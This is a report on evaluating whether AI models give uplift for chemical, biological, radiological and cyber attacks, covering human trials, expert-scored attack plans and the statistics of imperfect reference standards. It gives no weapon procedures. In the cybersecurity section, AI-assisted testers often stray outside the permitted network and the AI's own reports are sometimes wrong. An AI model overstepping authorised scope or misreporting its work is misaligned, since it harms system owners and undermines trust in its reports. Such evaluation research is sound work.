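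In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and RAND showed in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that nearly half of those 56 plans could not have worked. They compared the participants' requests with their laboratory notebooks and found that many people had asked for several items, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. The reanalysis therefore counted what each person had used in their last attempt.

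| Participants with AI | Original coding | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had a plan that could have worked | 56 (assumed) | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 27 had used the wrong combination of materials, and four had used the right combination but the wrong method. Manual skill could not have fixed any of these 31 mistakes. Choosing correctly was a purely computational problem, where one would expect AI to be most useful, but the models had often given wrong advice in their conversations with participants.

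This considerably weakens the explanation that participants lacked skill, but doesn't rule it out. More than half of the people with a workable plan still failed. Those who chose well may also have been more capable or careful than the rest, in which case 41% is too high an estimate for everyone else. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that those who chose badly might have failed at the bench anyway, and present 41% as an upper bound on the success rate.

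The reanalysis followed only the group with AI and not the internet group, so it can't show whether AI led people to choose better or worse than they would have without it. The original paper reported that the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates, but that comparison depended on the coding that turned out to be too generous. The trial's main result doesn't change, since the same nine people completed the core tasks.

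In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio researchers Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) warn biosecurity professionals against relying too heavily on laboratory inexperience as a protection. Mak is an author of both pieces. The notebook evidence gives their warning some support, because 12 of 29 novices with a workable plan finished a demanding task within eight weeks without a teacher. However, it was a simplified version of one task, and success at producing the virus was nearly as rare.

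The more useful finding for designing screens is that models with excellent benchmark scores gave bad advice on a problem whose answer a computer could check. A screen that included this problem, worded as a confused novice would word it, might have predicted some of the trial's disappointing result at very little cost.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the mid-2025 models made, and that the older models handled poorly written prompts much less well. The researchers expect future trials to find more uplift. A rough calculation suggests how much the result might change with better advice at this one step. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 participants, or 32%, would have completed the task. In the internet group 18% completed it, so the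 uplift ratio would have been about 1.75 instead of 0.85. If all 77 had reached a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, the ratio would have been about 2.2.

That calculation probably overstates the gain at this step, because it applies the success rate of the people who chose well to everyone. It also leaves out any improvement in the advice that newer models give during laboratory work. Only a new trial can show what novices would do with the better advice, and no laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published.

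### Direct checks in cybersecurity

Biologists can't ask participants to make a dangerous agent, so they measure success on a harmless substitute and debate how well the results apply to the real one. The virus in Active Site's trial, for example, was simpler to make than some dangerous ones. In cybersecurity, researchers can build a private copy of the kind of network an attacker would target, let participants try to break in, and check the computer logs to see whether they succeeded.

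In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on penetration testing, in which security specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They matched participants with similar experience into 20 pairs. One member of each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code, a programming tool, running on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while the other could use no AI. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical network.

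The researchers accepted a finding only if the record of what had happened on the machines supported it. This mattered because the AI's reports were sometimes wrong or incomplete. Together, the participants and a separate AI agent produced 128 distinct findings. Two experts rated how serious each one was, and a third settled disagreements, so the value assigned to a success still depended on human judgement.

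Participants with AI made more valid findings, reached more of the network and were more likely to find something on its internal machines, which outsiders can't reach directly. But the highest individual score went to someone working without AI. Participants with AI also entered systems outside the permitted area much more often, which is a serious fault in a professional test but would matter little to a criminal.

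When Yu and colleagues let the same AI tool attack the network alone, it failed to gain a foothold on any internal machine. A screen that tested only the model and used a foothold as its cut-off would have cleared a model that helps skilled people get further. In the biology trial, by contrast, the models alone often beat the people using them. A single run is weak evidence, but together the two trials suggest that a model's solo performance can understate or overstate uplift.

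The experiment was also much easier to repeat. It took 320 participant-hours, compared with more than 22,000 in Active Site's laboratory, so it could include a model from the same year. Each person could make many findings of different value, so the researchers didn't have to rely on a handful of complete successes. But the participants were matched on their experience of penetration testing, so the result is weak evidence of what a novice could do.

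### Which target condition each trial can represent

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking of any safety evaluation what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. The Scale AI and SecureBio trial measured whether novices could answer difficult questions and complete digital tasks, so it can serve as a proxy for uplift in biological knowledge and computer-based planning. A model that gave no uplift on these tasks would be unlikely to teach a beginner much in a laboratory. Uplift on them means the model has lowered one barrier, but the trial can't show how much the remaining barriers matter.

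Active Site's trial is evidence about uplift in basic laboratory work by novices who already have a place to work, the right supplies and a couple of months. Such work is closer than answering questions to the harm that developers worry about, so a large effect in a future trial of this kind would be much harder to dismiss than a high score on questions. Active Site's negative result is less informative, because the floor effect meant that the trial could not rule out a sizeable uplift on the full sequence.

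Neither biology trial represents experts, though some of the most worrying forms of uplift would involve them. METR gives the example of AI helping teams of specialists design new weapons. Specialists are harder to recruit than students, and success is difficult to define when the task is to invent something new. Researchers would also have to take more care, since the experiment itself could produce dangerous knowledge.

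A developer should therefore use a laboratory trial as the reference standard if its threshold concerns novices with a laboratory, but can use a computer-based trial if its threshold concerns access to expert knowledge. If the policy is too vague to show which case applies, the developer can choose a trial that gives the result it prefers.

### How long a result lasts

Participants in Active Site's trial began with the models available in late June 2025. They gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, these models were all at least six months old, and Active Site calls the result a snapshot of mid-2025.

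The label for those models stays true, so an evaluator can still compare their benchmark scores with the uplift they gave that summer. But it becomes a less reliable guide to later models, and this happens faster for a negative result. If mid-2025 models helped novices answer virology questions, stronger models will almost certainly do so too, whereas the next generation might help novices in a laboratory even if mid-2025 models failed to. The reanalysis found that many of the failures began with bad advice, which developers can fix with a better model, so the negative result will become outdated even sooner.

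Users also change. Four in ten people in Active Site's AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a problem. The group had received four hours of training in using AI. Their belief that the models were helping them fell between the second week and the eighth, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. More practised users might have got more from the same models, but the trial doesn't directly support this, since those who used AI more heavily were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

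The comparison group's results may stay useful for longer. Active Site has measured the success rate of novices who use only the internet, a figure that experts had previously disputed. Later researchers could use it to choose tasks of suitable difficulty, but they would still need their own control group, because new participants might be more or less able. Finding people to work without AI will also become harder. In the survey that accompanied the cybersecurity experiment, 167 people with penetration testing experience reported using AI widely at every stage of the work, so working without it is becoming an artificial condition for them.

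A negative laboratory result has no fixed expiry date, but it is hard to rely on once a clearly stronger model is out, which at the recent pace means within months. METR's proposal to repeat such trials about every six months fits that timescale. METR accepts that some models will be in use before anyone has tested them with human participants, and it limits the proposal to releases that a developer can reverse. A company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. METR also advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because safeguards can take months to develop.

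## How far can expert ratings of attack plans stand in for the truth?

Laboratory trials take months, but developers usually have only days or weeks before a release, so they often use a planning exercise instead. Participants spend a few hours writing a plan for an attack, some with an AI model and others with only the internet. Specialists then score the plans, ideally without knowing who had the model. Because nobody carries out the plans, each score is an expert's forecast, based on reading the plan, of whether its author could carry it out.

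*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a July 2026 study by Amazon, lists several early exercises, which found little uplift. The research organisation RAND compared 15 teams planning a biological attack with or without a language model, and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students, and found at most a mild benefit, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Anthropic found no significant uplift in a 2024 trial with 30 experts.

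### Amazon's study of four kinds of weapon

Amazon's own study was much larger, testing one unreleased model with 527 participants divided among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Participants needed at least one relevant college-level course, except in the nuclear scenario, but Amazon excluded anyone with a degree in the subject. Each participant received a fictional attacker's life story, a target and a budget.

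Each domain had three groups of 35 to 49 people.

| Group | First day (six hours) | Second day (four hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Write a plan with a search engine | – |
| Treatment | Write a plan with the model | – |
| Crossover | Write a plan with a search engine | Revise the plan with the model |

This design allows two comparisons. For writing, Amazon compared the treatment group's plans with all the plans that people wrote without the model. For revising, it compared the crossover group's second-day plans with the same people's first-day plans.

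Sixty-seven experts scored the plans. Two technical experts and two operational experts, with backgrounds in fields such as terrorism research or law enforcement, rated each plan. Amazon brought in another expert when they disagreed widely. Staff removed phrases such as "the LLM told me" to keep the experts from guessing who had used the model.

Amazon's rule for "material uplift" requires at least one score, such as the accuracy of one step, to improve in both comparisons. Each improvement must be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale.

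The revising comparison has a serious weakness because nobody revised a plan without the model. Plans might have improved simply because participants had four more hours to work on them. This alone can't produce a finding of material uplift, since the writing comparison must also show an improvement, but it makes half of the rule easier to satisfy.

### One domain out of four

Experts also judged whether the model taught as well as an experienced teacher with a PhD. Amazon set a low cut-off, requiring 10% of the sampled conversations to reach that level.

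| Domain | Conversations rated expert-level | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |

We can treat the expert-level rating as a screening test and material uplift as the reference standard. The test was positive in the one domain with uplift and in all three without it, so its sensitivity was 100% (95% interval 2.5% to 100%) and its specificity was 0% (95% interval 0% to 71%).

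Even those intervals are too narrow, because they treat the four cases as unrelated. Amazon tested only one model, so the table shows how a rating varies among weapon domains but can't show how well the rating would sort models. The screen and the reference standard also used many of the same plans, so if the participants with the model happened to be unusually capable, they could have raised both results.

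A cut-off of 50% would have cleared the nuclear and biological domains, but we would be choosing it after seeing the results. It would still have flagged the chemical domain. Experts rated the model's instruction almost identically in the chemical and radiological domains, although it materially improved people's plans in only one of them, and any cut-off between the two ratings would have misclassified both domains.

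Amazon responded to the radiological result by adding training data aimed at the problem and updating its content filter. When it repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

### What happens when a rule combines criteria

Requiring two comparisons to agree reduces false alarms but also makes real uplift harder to detect. Suppose the comparisons are independent, and each has 80% power to detect a real improvement and a 5% chance of a false positive.

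| Rule | Chance of detecting real uplift | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison only | 80% | 5% |
| Both must succeed | 64% | 0.25% |
| Either may succeed | 96% | 9.75% |

To get back to 80% when both must succeed, each comparison would need about 89% power.

Amazon's two comparisons aren't independent, because the crossover group's first-day plans appear in both. If those plans were weak by chance, the model would look better at both writing and revising. If each comparison has 80% power, the chance that both succeed is therefore between 64% and 80%.

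The 10% requirement makes borderline uplift even harder to detect. If a model's true effect is exactly 10% of the scale, the measured effect will fall below 10% about half the time, no matter how many people take part. Two independent comparisons will both reach 10% about a quarter of the time.

The correction for multiple scores also reduces power. Amazon used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. The biological domain had 49 plans written with the model and 90 written without it. If scores have a standard deviation of 20% of the scale, one uncorrected test would have about 80% power to detect an improvement of 10% of the scale. Correcting for ten tests would reduce that to about 50%, though the test would still almost certainly detect an improvement of 20% of the scale. On these assumptions, the negative results in three domains are good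 evidence against a large effect on any score but weak evidence against one near the threshold.

The rule is more lenient in one respect, because any one of the many scores is enough to satisfy it. Experts rated each step as if all the earlier steps had succeeded, so a model could count as giving material uplift if it improved one step of a plan that would fail at another.

Amazon's researchers partly tie expert ratings to real outcomes with a reliability criterion, which plans meet if the experts' average estimate of their chance of success exceeds the historical success rate of real plots. In the records they used, 55% of chemical plots led to someone using a chemical agent, compared with 26% of biological plots and 7% of radiological ones. The radiological plans passed with an estimated 23% chance of delivering the weapon, but would have failed against either of the other two thresholds.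 The criterion doesn't measure uplift, because it doesn't compare the plans with those of people who lacked the model.

The best rule depends on the target condition. If a policy concerns beginners starting from nothing, the writing comparison is the relevant one, and also requiring improvement in revising would clear some models the policy is meant to catch. If it concerns any kind of help, the developer should accept either comparison and correct for making two comparisons. In the chemical domain, the model improved operational scores when people revised their plans, though the gain only approached the threshold. A slightly looser rule that accepted either comparison could have labelled that domain positive too. The miniature table would then show two detections out of two and no correct clearances out of two, even though the plans and ratings were unchanged.

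### How reliable are the experts?

Technical and operational experts both estimated the chance that each whole plan would succeed. The two groups' average estimates were close for radiological plans but far apart for biological ones.

| Estimate, for plans made with the model | Technical experts | Operational experts | Amazon's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiological: weapon delivered | 23% | 25% | 7% |
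| Chemical: weapon delivered | 11% | 23% | 55% |
| Biological: weapon delivered | 7% | 25% | 26% |
| Biological: at least 100 casualties | 2.6% | 19.6% | 4% |

Amazon used the lower of the two panels' averages, which put the biological plans below the casualty threshold. Averaging the two panels would have given about 11%, well above the threshold. There may be good reasons to trust microbiologists over counter-terrorism specialists here, but using the lower figure makes a miss more likely, and a miss is usually the worse error.

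The chemical estimates also look odd beside the historical record. Technical experts gave the plans an 11% chance of delivering the weapon and an 11% chance of causing at least 100 casualties, which would mean that almost every attack that reached the release stage caused that many. In the database Amazon used, only 11 of the 214 plots that used a chemical agent did, or about 5%. A higher rate would be reasonable for this scenario, which was set at a large public event, but a rate near 100% is hard to believe.

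Medicine also relies on expert judgement when no single test can settle a diagnosis, as in some studies of heart failure. A panel of doctors reviews the available information about each patient and agrees on a diagnosis. This works best when the members make different mistakes. If three doctors are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If they share a mistaken belief, a larger panel won't correct it. (Experts can also share mistakes with the screen itself, which is a separate problem.)

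What panel members know can also sway their judgments, so careful researchers hide the index test result from them. In the cervical smear study, the difference between the two clinics shrank when pathologists stopped seeing the women's histories. Amazon similarly hid from its raters which plans came from people with access to the model.

A medical panel can often see what happened to a patient over the following months, so a doctor who keeps making the same mistake has a chance to find out. Graders of attack plans never learn which of their forecasts were wrong, because nobody will carry out the plans.

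A harmless laboratory task offers a partial check on expert ratings. In Active Site's trial, nearly half of the DNA assembly plans first coded as correct turned out to be unworkable, and most people with a workable plan still failed. An evaluator who had judged only the plans would have greatly overestimated what those novices could do. If experts overrate plans made with and without AI equally, comparing the two is still informative. But if AI makes a bad plan read better, experts' scores will overstate uplift.

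### What developers' own trials have found

In 2025 Anthropic ran a planning trial on acquiring biological weapons, with eight to ten people in each group. Amazon's review gives uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. Setting a threshold in advance prevents a developer from moving it to suit the result, but no model could have reached the fivefold threshold used in this trial. A twofold threshold would have labelled Opus 4 positive and Sonnet 4 negative.

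Anthropic's 2026 assessments rely more heavily on experts. According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report that accompanies its release), more than a dozen specialists rated the model's uplift from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). A median of 2 or more would be a meaningful signal that the model could help people with basic training make known weapons. A rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, would signal a plausible ability to help develop new ones.

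The median was 2 and nobody gave a 4, so the model met the lower standard but not the higher one. If the 12 experts were a random sample of qualified people, the absence of any 4s would put the share who would give a 4 below about 26%. That is less than a third, so the panel was large enough to be informative about biology. But only two experts assessed chemical weapons, too few to satisfy a rule that requires three.

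Anthropic also ran trials in which people wrote plans with the model's help. In one, biology PhD graduates constructed catastrophic scenarios, and every plan had critical shortcomings. Another asked participants for a complete protocol for making a difficult virus. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the results, reports an average of 4.3 critical failures per plan for people using Mythos Preview and 6.6 for those using the older Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview users wrote clearly better plans, but a plan with four critical failures would still not work. Whether that counts as uplift depends on whether the target condition is a better plan or a workable one.

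The definition of the higher threshold has also changed. In April, it covered models that could "significantly help" capable teams make new weapons of exceptional destructiveness. Anthropic acknowledged that many models already met this definition if it was read literally. By September, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had redefined the threshold as the ability to substitute for the scarce specialists such a team would otherwise need. A study of screening accuracy that covered both models would have to apply one definition to both.

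Three chemistry experts assessed Mythos 5.1. Two gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. The median was therefore 3, but it would have been 0 if one of the experts who gave a 3 had given a 0 instead. None of them gave a 4, but with only three experts, as many as 71% of qualified chemists could still give one. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that Anthropic's judgement depends mostly on such exercises, which may have involved fewer than ten experts. The experts were also rating scenarios they had produced themselves with the model, so they knew it was involved.

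In another exercise, Anthropic had five PhD biologists, each paired with someone skilled in using language models, work on a harmless problem, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were generalists. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' reports from the others, and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concludes that the model largely closed the gap in expertise. That may be right, but graders who can't recognise expertise would produce the same result. No specialists or generalists worked without the model for comparison, so we can't tell which explanation is correct.

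Anthropic repeated this kind of exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card's finding that no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. The model was apparently saving much more time without making the plans feasible. Mowshowitz agrees that the model doesn't cross the higher threshold, but wants to know what number would have changed the decision and doubts that this method will give warning before a model crosses it.

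OpenAI's November assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra included an even smaller panel. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that two leading experts in pandemic science used a version of the model without safeguards to look for new biological threats. They found that it struggled to combine known concepts into creative scenarios. This is useful evidence about one weakness, but the exercise had no comparison group, so it can't measure uplift. OpenAI also tested how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could run alone, and said it had not yet set a threshold for concern.

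Developers' verdicts can differ even for closely related models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* states that the company's assessments show Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards, could give a malicious actor "significant uplift". Yet in the September card, Anthropic writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether the slightly more capable Mythos 5.1 passes even the lower threshold. A company deciding on safeguards can sensibly treat a model as dangerous in either case, but that doesn't give an evaluator a definite label.

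### When "no uplift shown" becomes "no uplift"

The evaluation of Beam, a model from the American developer Reflection AI, shows how an uncertain result can turn into a negative label. In the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus in a laboratory. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Both models are free to download. Nobody worked without AI. An expert marked each plan against 14 pass-or-fail criteria with different weights.

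| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who scored zero | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Average score | 0.4 | 6.6 |

One person in the Kimi K3 group scored 56, about 85% of the group's total. If that person had been assigned to Beam and done equally well, Beam would have had the higher average. Reflection AI acknowledges the small sample and the outlier but concludes that neither model gives novice attackers material uplift.

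The conclusion would follow if nobody could succeed with the model's help, because the model then couldn't have added any successes and a group without AI would be unnecessary. But ten people are far too few to establish that. One of the ten Beam users scored above zero, so the 95% interval for the share of such novices who would do so extends to about 45%. Even if every participant failed, a developer would need about 72 participants for the interval to exclude a success rate of 5%.

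Adding ten people with only the internet would not have helped much. Suppose none of them could score above zero and a model enabled one novice in five to do so. The difference would be statistically significant only if at least five of the ten people with the model scored above zero, which would happen about 3% of the time.

Refusals might also explain part of Beam's low score. On a separate test, Beam refused 65% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 36%. Beam's weights are public, so people could retrain it to refuse less often. A score lowered by refusals would understate the help they could then get from it.

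Reflection AI mainly wanted to know whether releasing Beam would add to the risk from models that people can already download, and Kimi K3 is a reasonable baseline for that question. The result is slight evidence that Beam helps less than Kimi K3. Uplift over the internet is a different target condition, and the result doesn't rule it out for either model.

Beam answered 52% of the VCT's text-only questions correctly, compared with 21% for experts, so a screen with its cut-off at the expert average would flag it. If an evaluator accepted Reflection AI's conclusion as the reference standard, that flag would count as a false alarm and lower the screen's measured specificity. But the trial is too small to show that the flag was wrong, so the evaluator should label Beam "undecided". A trial would justify the label "no uplift" only if the upper end of its interval estimate lay below the uplift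 named in the target condition.

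## What if the reference standard is itself wrong?

A trial can miss real uplift. If the screen correctly flagged the model, a study that uses the trial as its reference standard will then count the flag as a false alarm. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, distinguishes a test's true accuracy from its "apparent" accuracy, its agreement with an imperfect reference. Apparent accuracy can be too low or too high, depending on whether the test and the reference tend to be wrong on the same cases.

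### Unrelated mistakes

Suppose 400 AI models, 100 of which give uplift, go through both the earlier screen and a trial. The screen has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and the trial has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%. A sensitivity of 60% is realistic because a trial's power is its sensitivity to an effect of a given size, and the power of Active Site's laboratory trial fell well short of the planned 90%.

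If the screen's errors are also independent of the trial's, the screen flags 90% of the models with uplift and 20% of those without it, whether or not the trial classifies them correctly.

| | Trial finds uplift | Trial finds no uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 100 models with uplift | 60 (screen flags 54) | 40 (screen flags 36) |
| 300 models without uplift | 15 (screen flags 3) | 285 (screen flags 57) |
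| All 400 | 75 (screen flags 57) | 325 (screen flags 93) |

The evaluator sees only the bottom row. The screen's apparent sensitivity is 57 ÷ 75 = 76%, and its apparent specificity is 232 ÷ 325, or about 71%. Of the 93 apparent false alarms, 36 are models with uplift that the screen caught and the trial missed. In general, if p is the prevalence, Se and Sp are the screen's sensitivity and specificity, and Se′ and Sp′ are the trial's,

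apparent sensitivity = [p × Se × Se′ + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)(1 − Sp′)] ÷ [p × Se′ + (1 − p)(1 − Sp′)]

apparent specificity = [p(1 − Se)(1 − Se′) + (1 − p) × Sp × Sp′] ÷ [p(1 − Se′) + (1 − p) × Sp′]

Even a flawless screen would appear to have 80% sensitivity and 88% specificity when measured against this trial. Obradović notes that a conventional study can never show that a new test is better than the reference standard, even when it is.

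Apparent accuracy also changes with prevalence. If only 5% of the 400 models gave uplift, the trial would detect 12 of them and wrongly find uplift in 19 others, and the screen's apparent sensitivity would fall to 47% although nothing about the screen had changed. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, found the same effect in simulations. Researchers often prefer sensitivity and specificity because these measures don't depend on prevalence, but that advantage can disappear when the reference is imperfect.

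*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* describes formulas that correct this kind of distortion. Here they would recover the screen's true 90% and 80%, but they require the reference's error rates and assume that the errors are independent.

### Shared mistakes

If a screen and its reference both rely on written answers, a model that writes well about virology may do well on both without helping anyone in a laboratory, while a model that is mainly good at diagnosing problems from photographs may do badly on both. In each case the screen and the reference make the same mistake, so the screen's result is counted as correct.

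Suppose a second, worse screen has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 80%, but shares most of the reference's mistakes. It flags 54 of the 60 models whose uplift the reference detects and 6 of the 40 whose uplift the reference misses. It also flags 14 of the reference's 15 false positives and 46 of the other 285 models without uplift. Its apparent sensitivity is 68 ÷ 75 = 91% and its apparent specificity is 273 ÷ 325 = 84%. An evaluator relying on these figures would choose it over the better screen, whose apparent sensitivity and specificity were 76% and 71%.

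Even a moderate correlation between a test's results and the reference's among people who have the disease can make the test appear more sensitive than it is. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which the reference detects half of all cases and never gives a false positive. With a correlation of 0.4, a test with a true sensitivity of 80% appears to have a sensitivity of 96%.

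In dentistry, for example, Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the reference was a person's reading of the same image the AI had seen, or the reviewers couldn't establish what it was. Yet in a study of human jaws, a single digital X-ray showed only 27% of the lesions that tissue examination confirmed. One commercial system had a sensitivity of 92.3% against readers of the same images and 47.9% against specialists reading three-dimensional scans, though other differences between the evaluations may explain some of the gap.

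The random error in a small uplift trial is probably mostly independent of the errors in a benchmark, so it will tend to make a good screen look less accurate than it is. If the trial and the benchmark use overlapping tasks, that will tend to inflate the apparent accuracy of a bad screen. Both problems can affect the same study, so an evaluator can't assume that a screen is at least as accurate as it appears.

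### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A related problem is estimating how many models give uplift when only the screen's results are available. Some flags are false and some models with uplift go unflagged, so

share flagged = Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

Solving for p gives the formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

p = (share flagged + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

If the original screen flags 40% of a group, the estimated prevalence is (0.40 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.20 ÷ 0.70, or about 29%. A developer could use that figure as a prior for a similar new model, but couldn't tell from it which flags were correct.

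Researchers have recently applied the formula to AI graders, AI models that mark other models' answers. The share of answers marked correct replaces the share flagged. This matters for any screen with open-ended questions, because the grader's errors change the score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. A model that answers 30% of the questions correctly would score 48%, while one that answers more than 75% correctly would score too low. Lee and colleagues estimate the grader's error rates from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have also marked, and they treat the human marks as the truth.

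### Where the correction breaks

The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, measures how much better the test is than guessing. As it approaches zero, the formula magnifies small errors in the other figures. The formula can also give impossible results, such as an estimated prevalence of −14% if the original screen had flagged only 10% of a group.

The formula can't give a positive estimate when a test flags nothing, however well one knows the test's error rates. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them.

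A small calibration set is another obstacle. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 human-marked answers are enough for a 95% interval less than 10 points wide. But the grader in that example accepts 30% of the answers, the same share it would accept if every answer were wrong, so the interval is narrow partly because it is cut off at zero. By the same formula, if the grader accepted half of the answers, an interval that narrow would require nearly 900 human-marked answers, split equally between correct and incorrect ones.

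*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) allows for uncertainty in the grader's error rates when testing whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. Suppose the limit is 25%, and the grader catches 90% of failures but also flags 20% of good answers. With 10,000 machine-graded answers and exact knowledge of those error rates, a model would pass if its corrected failure rate was below about 24%. If the evaluator had to estimate the error rates from 100 human-marked answers, 25 of them failures, the corrected rate would have to be below about 16%. With the 100 human marks alone, the threshold would be about 18%, so in this case the machine-graded answers would not help, but a more accurate grader would.

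The error rates may also differ between the models under test. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), an AI grader marked two models' answers to biology questions. Se + Sp − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers but 0.09 for Gemma 3's. The table gives Gemma 3's estimated lead over Qwen 2.5 in percentage points.

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
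| True difference | +4.8 | – |
| Uncorrected grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Applying one set of error rates to both models made the comparison worse than leaving it uncorrected, and the problem was not visible from the interval, which was narrow. An evaluator takes the same risk by measuring a screen's accuracy on one model family and using it to correct results for another.

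The last method in the table starts from the human marks and uses the AI grades to make the estimate more precise. Chen, Lu and colleagues proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that this approach gives less variable estimates than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. But it generally needs human marks for each model. For uplift, that would mean running a trial of every new model, which the screen is supposed to avoid.

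Error rates can change with the wording of a prompt. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about invented films, cities and scientists, and compared an automatic grader with a separate AI rater. The grader's F1 score, a common summary of accuracy, was 0.916 out of 1, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six kinds of prompt. For one pair of prompts, correcting the grades reduced an apparent difference of 11 points to 3. With only 48 calibration answers per prompt, the interval for the corrected difference ran from −15 to +20.

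### Estimating accuracy without a trusted reference

Latent class analysis treats each case's true status as hidden, or latent, and infers it from how often several imperfect tests agree. One requirement is that the data provide at least as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. The unknowns are each test's sensitivity and specificity and each population's prevalence. Two yes-or-no tests have four possible combinations of results, but the shares must add up to 100%, so each population provides only three independent numbers.

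| Design | Equations | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Two tests, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 |

Siu Hui and Stephen Walter worked out the two-test, two-population case in 1980. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* gives their general rule that R tests require at least R ÷ (2^(R−1) − 1) populations.

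Enough equations don't guarantee a correct answer. The method for two populations also assumes that

- prevalence differs between the populations;
- each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both;
- the tests are conditionally independent, so once a case's true status is known, one test's result says nothing about the other's.

Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, add that the analyst must specify which way round the labels go, for example by assuming that one test is positive more often when the condition is present. Otherwise the same data would fit equally well with "uplift" and "no uplift" swapped.

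For example, suppose half of the models in one group and a tenth in another give uplift, and both groups go through the original screen and trial. The screen flags 55% of the first group and 27% of the second. The trial finds uplift in 32.5% and 10.5%, and both tests are positive for 27.5% and 6.3%. If the results were unrelated, both would be positive for only 17.9% of the first group (55% × 32.5%). They agree more often than that because both tests respond to uplift. Under the three assumptions, the equations have only one solution for the error rates and prevalences that fits all six figures.

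The next table shows what the same equations would give if an assumption were false. In the second row, the screen's and trial's results have a correlation of 0.4 both among models with uplift and among models without it. In the third, the screen's accuracy differs between the groups, as in the earlier example of spectrum effects.

| Situation | Screen's true sensitivity / specificity | Estimate |
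|---|---|---|
| Assumptions hold | 90% / 80% | 90% / 80% |
| Correlated errors | 90% / 80% | almost 100% / 86% |
| Different spectrum | 67% / 67% in the first group, 91% / 91% in the second | 65% / 95% |

The wrong estimates fit the data perfectly, because six unknowns can match six equations exactly, so the evaluator would not be able to detect the error from the results. In the third row, the estimated sensitivity is too low and the estimated specificity is too high in both groups.

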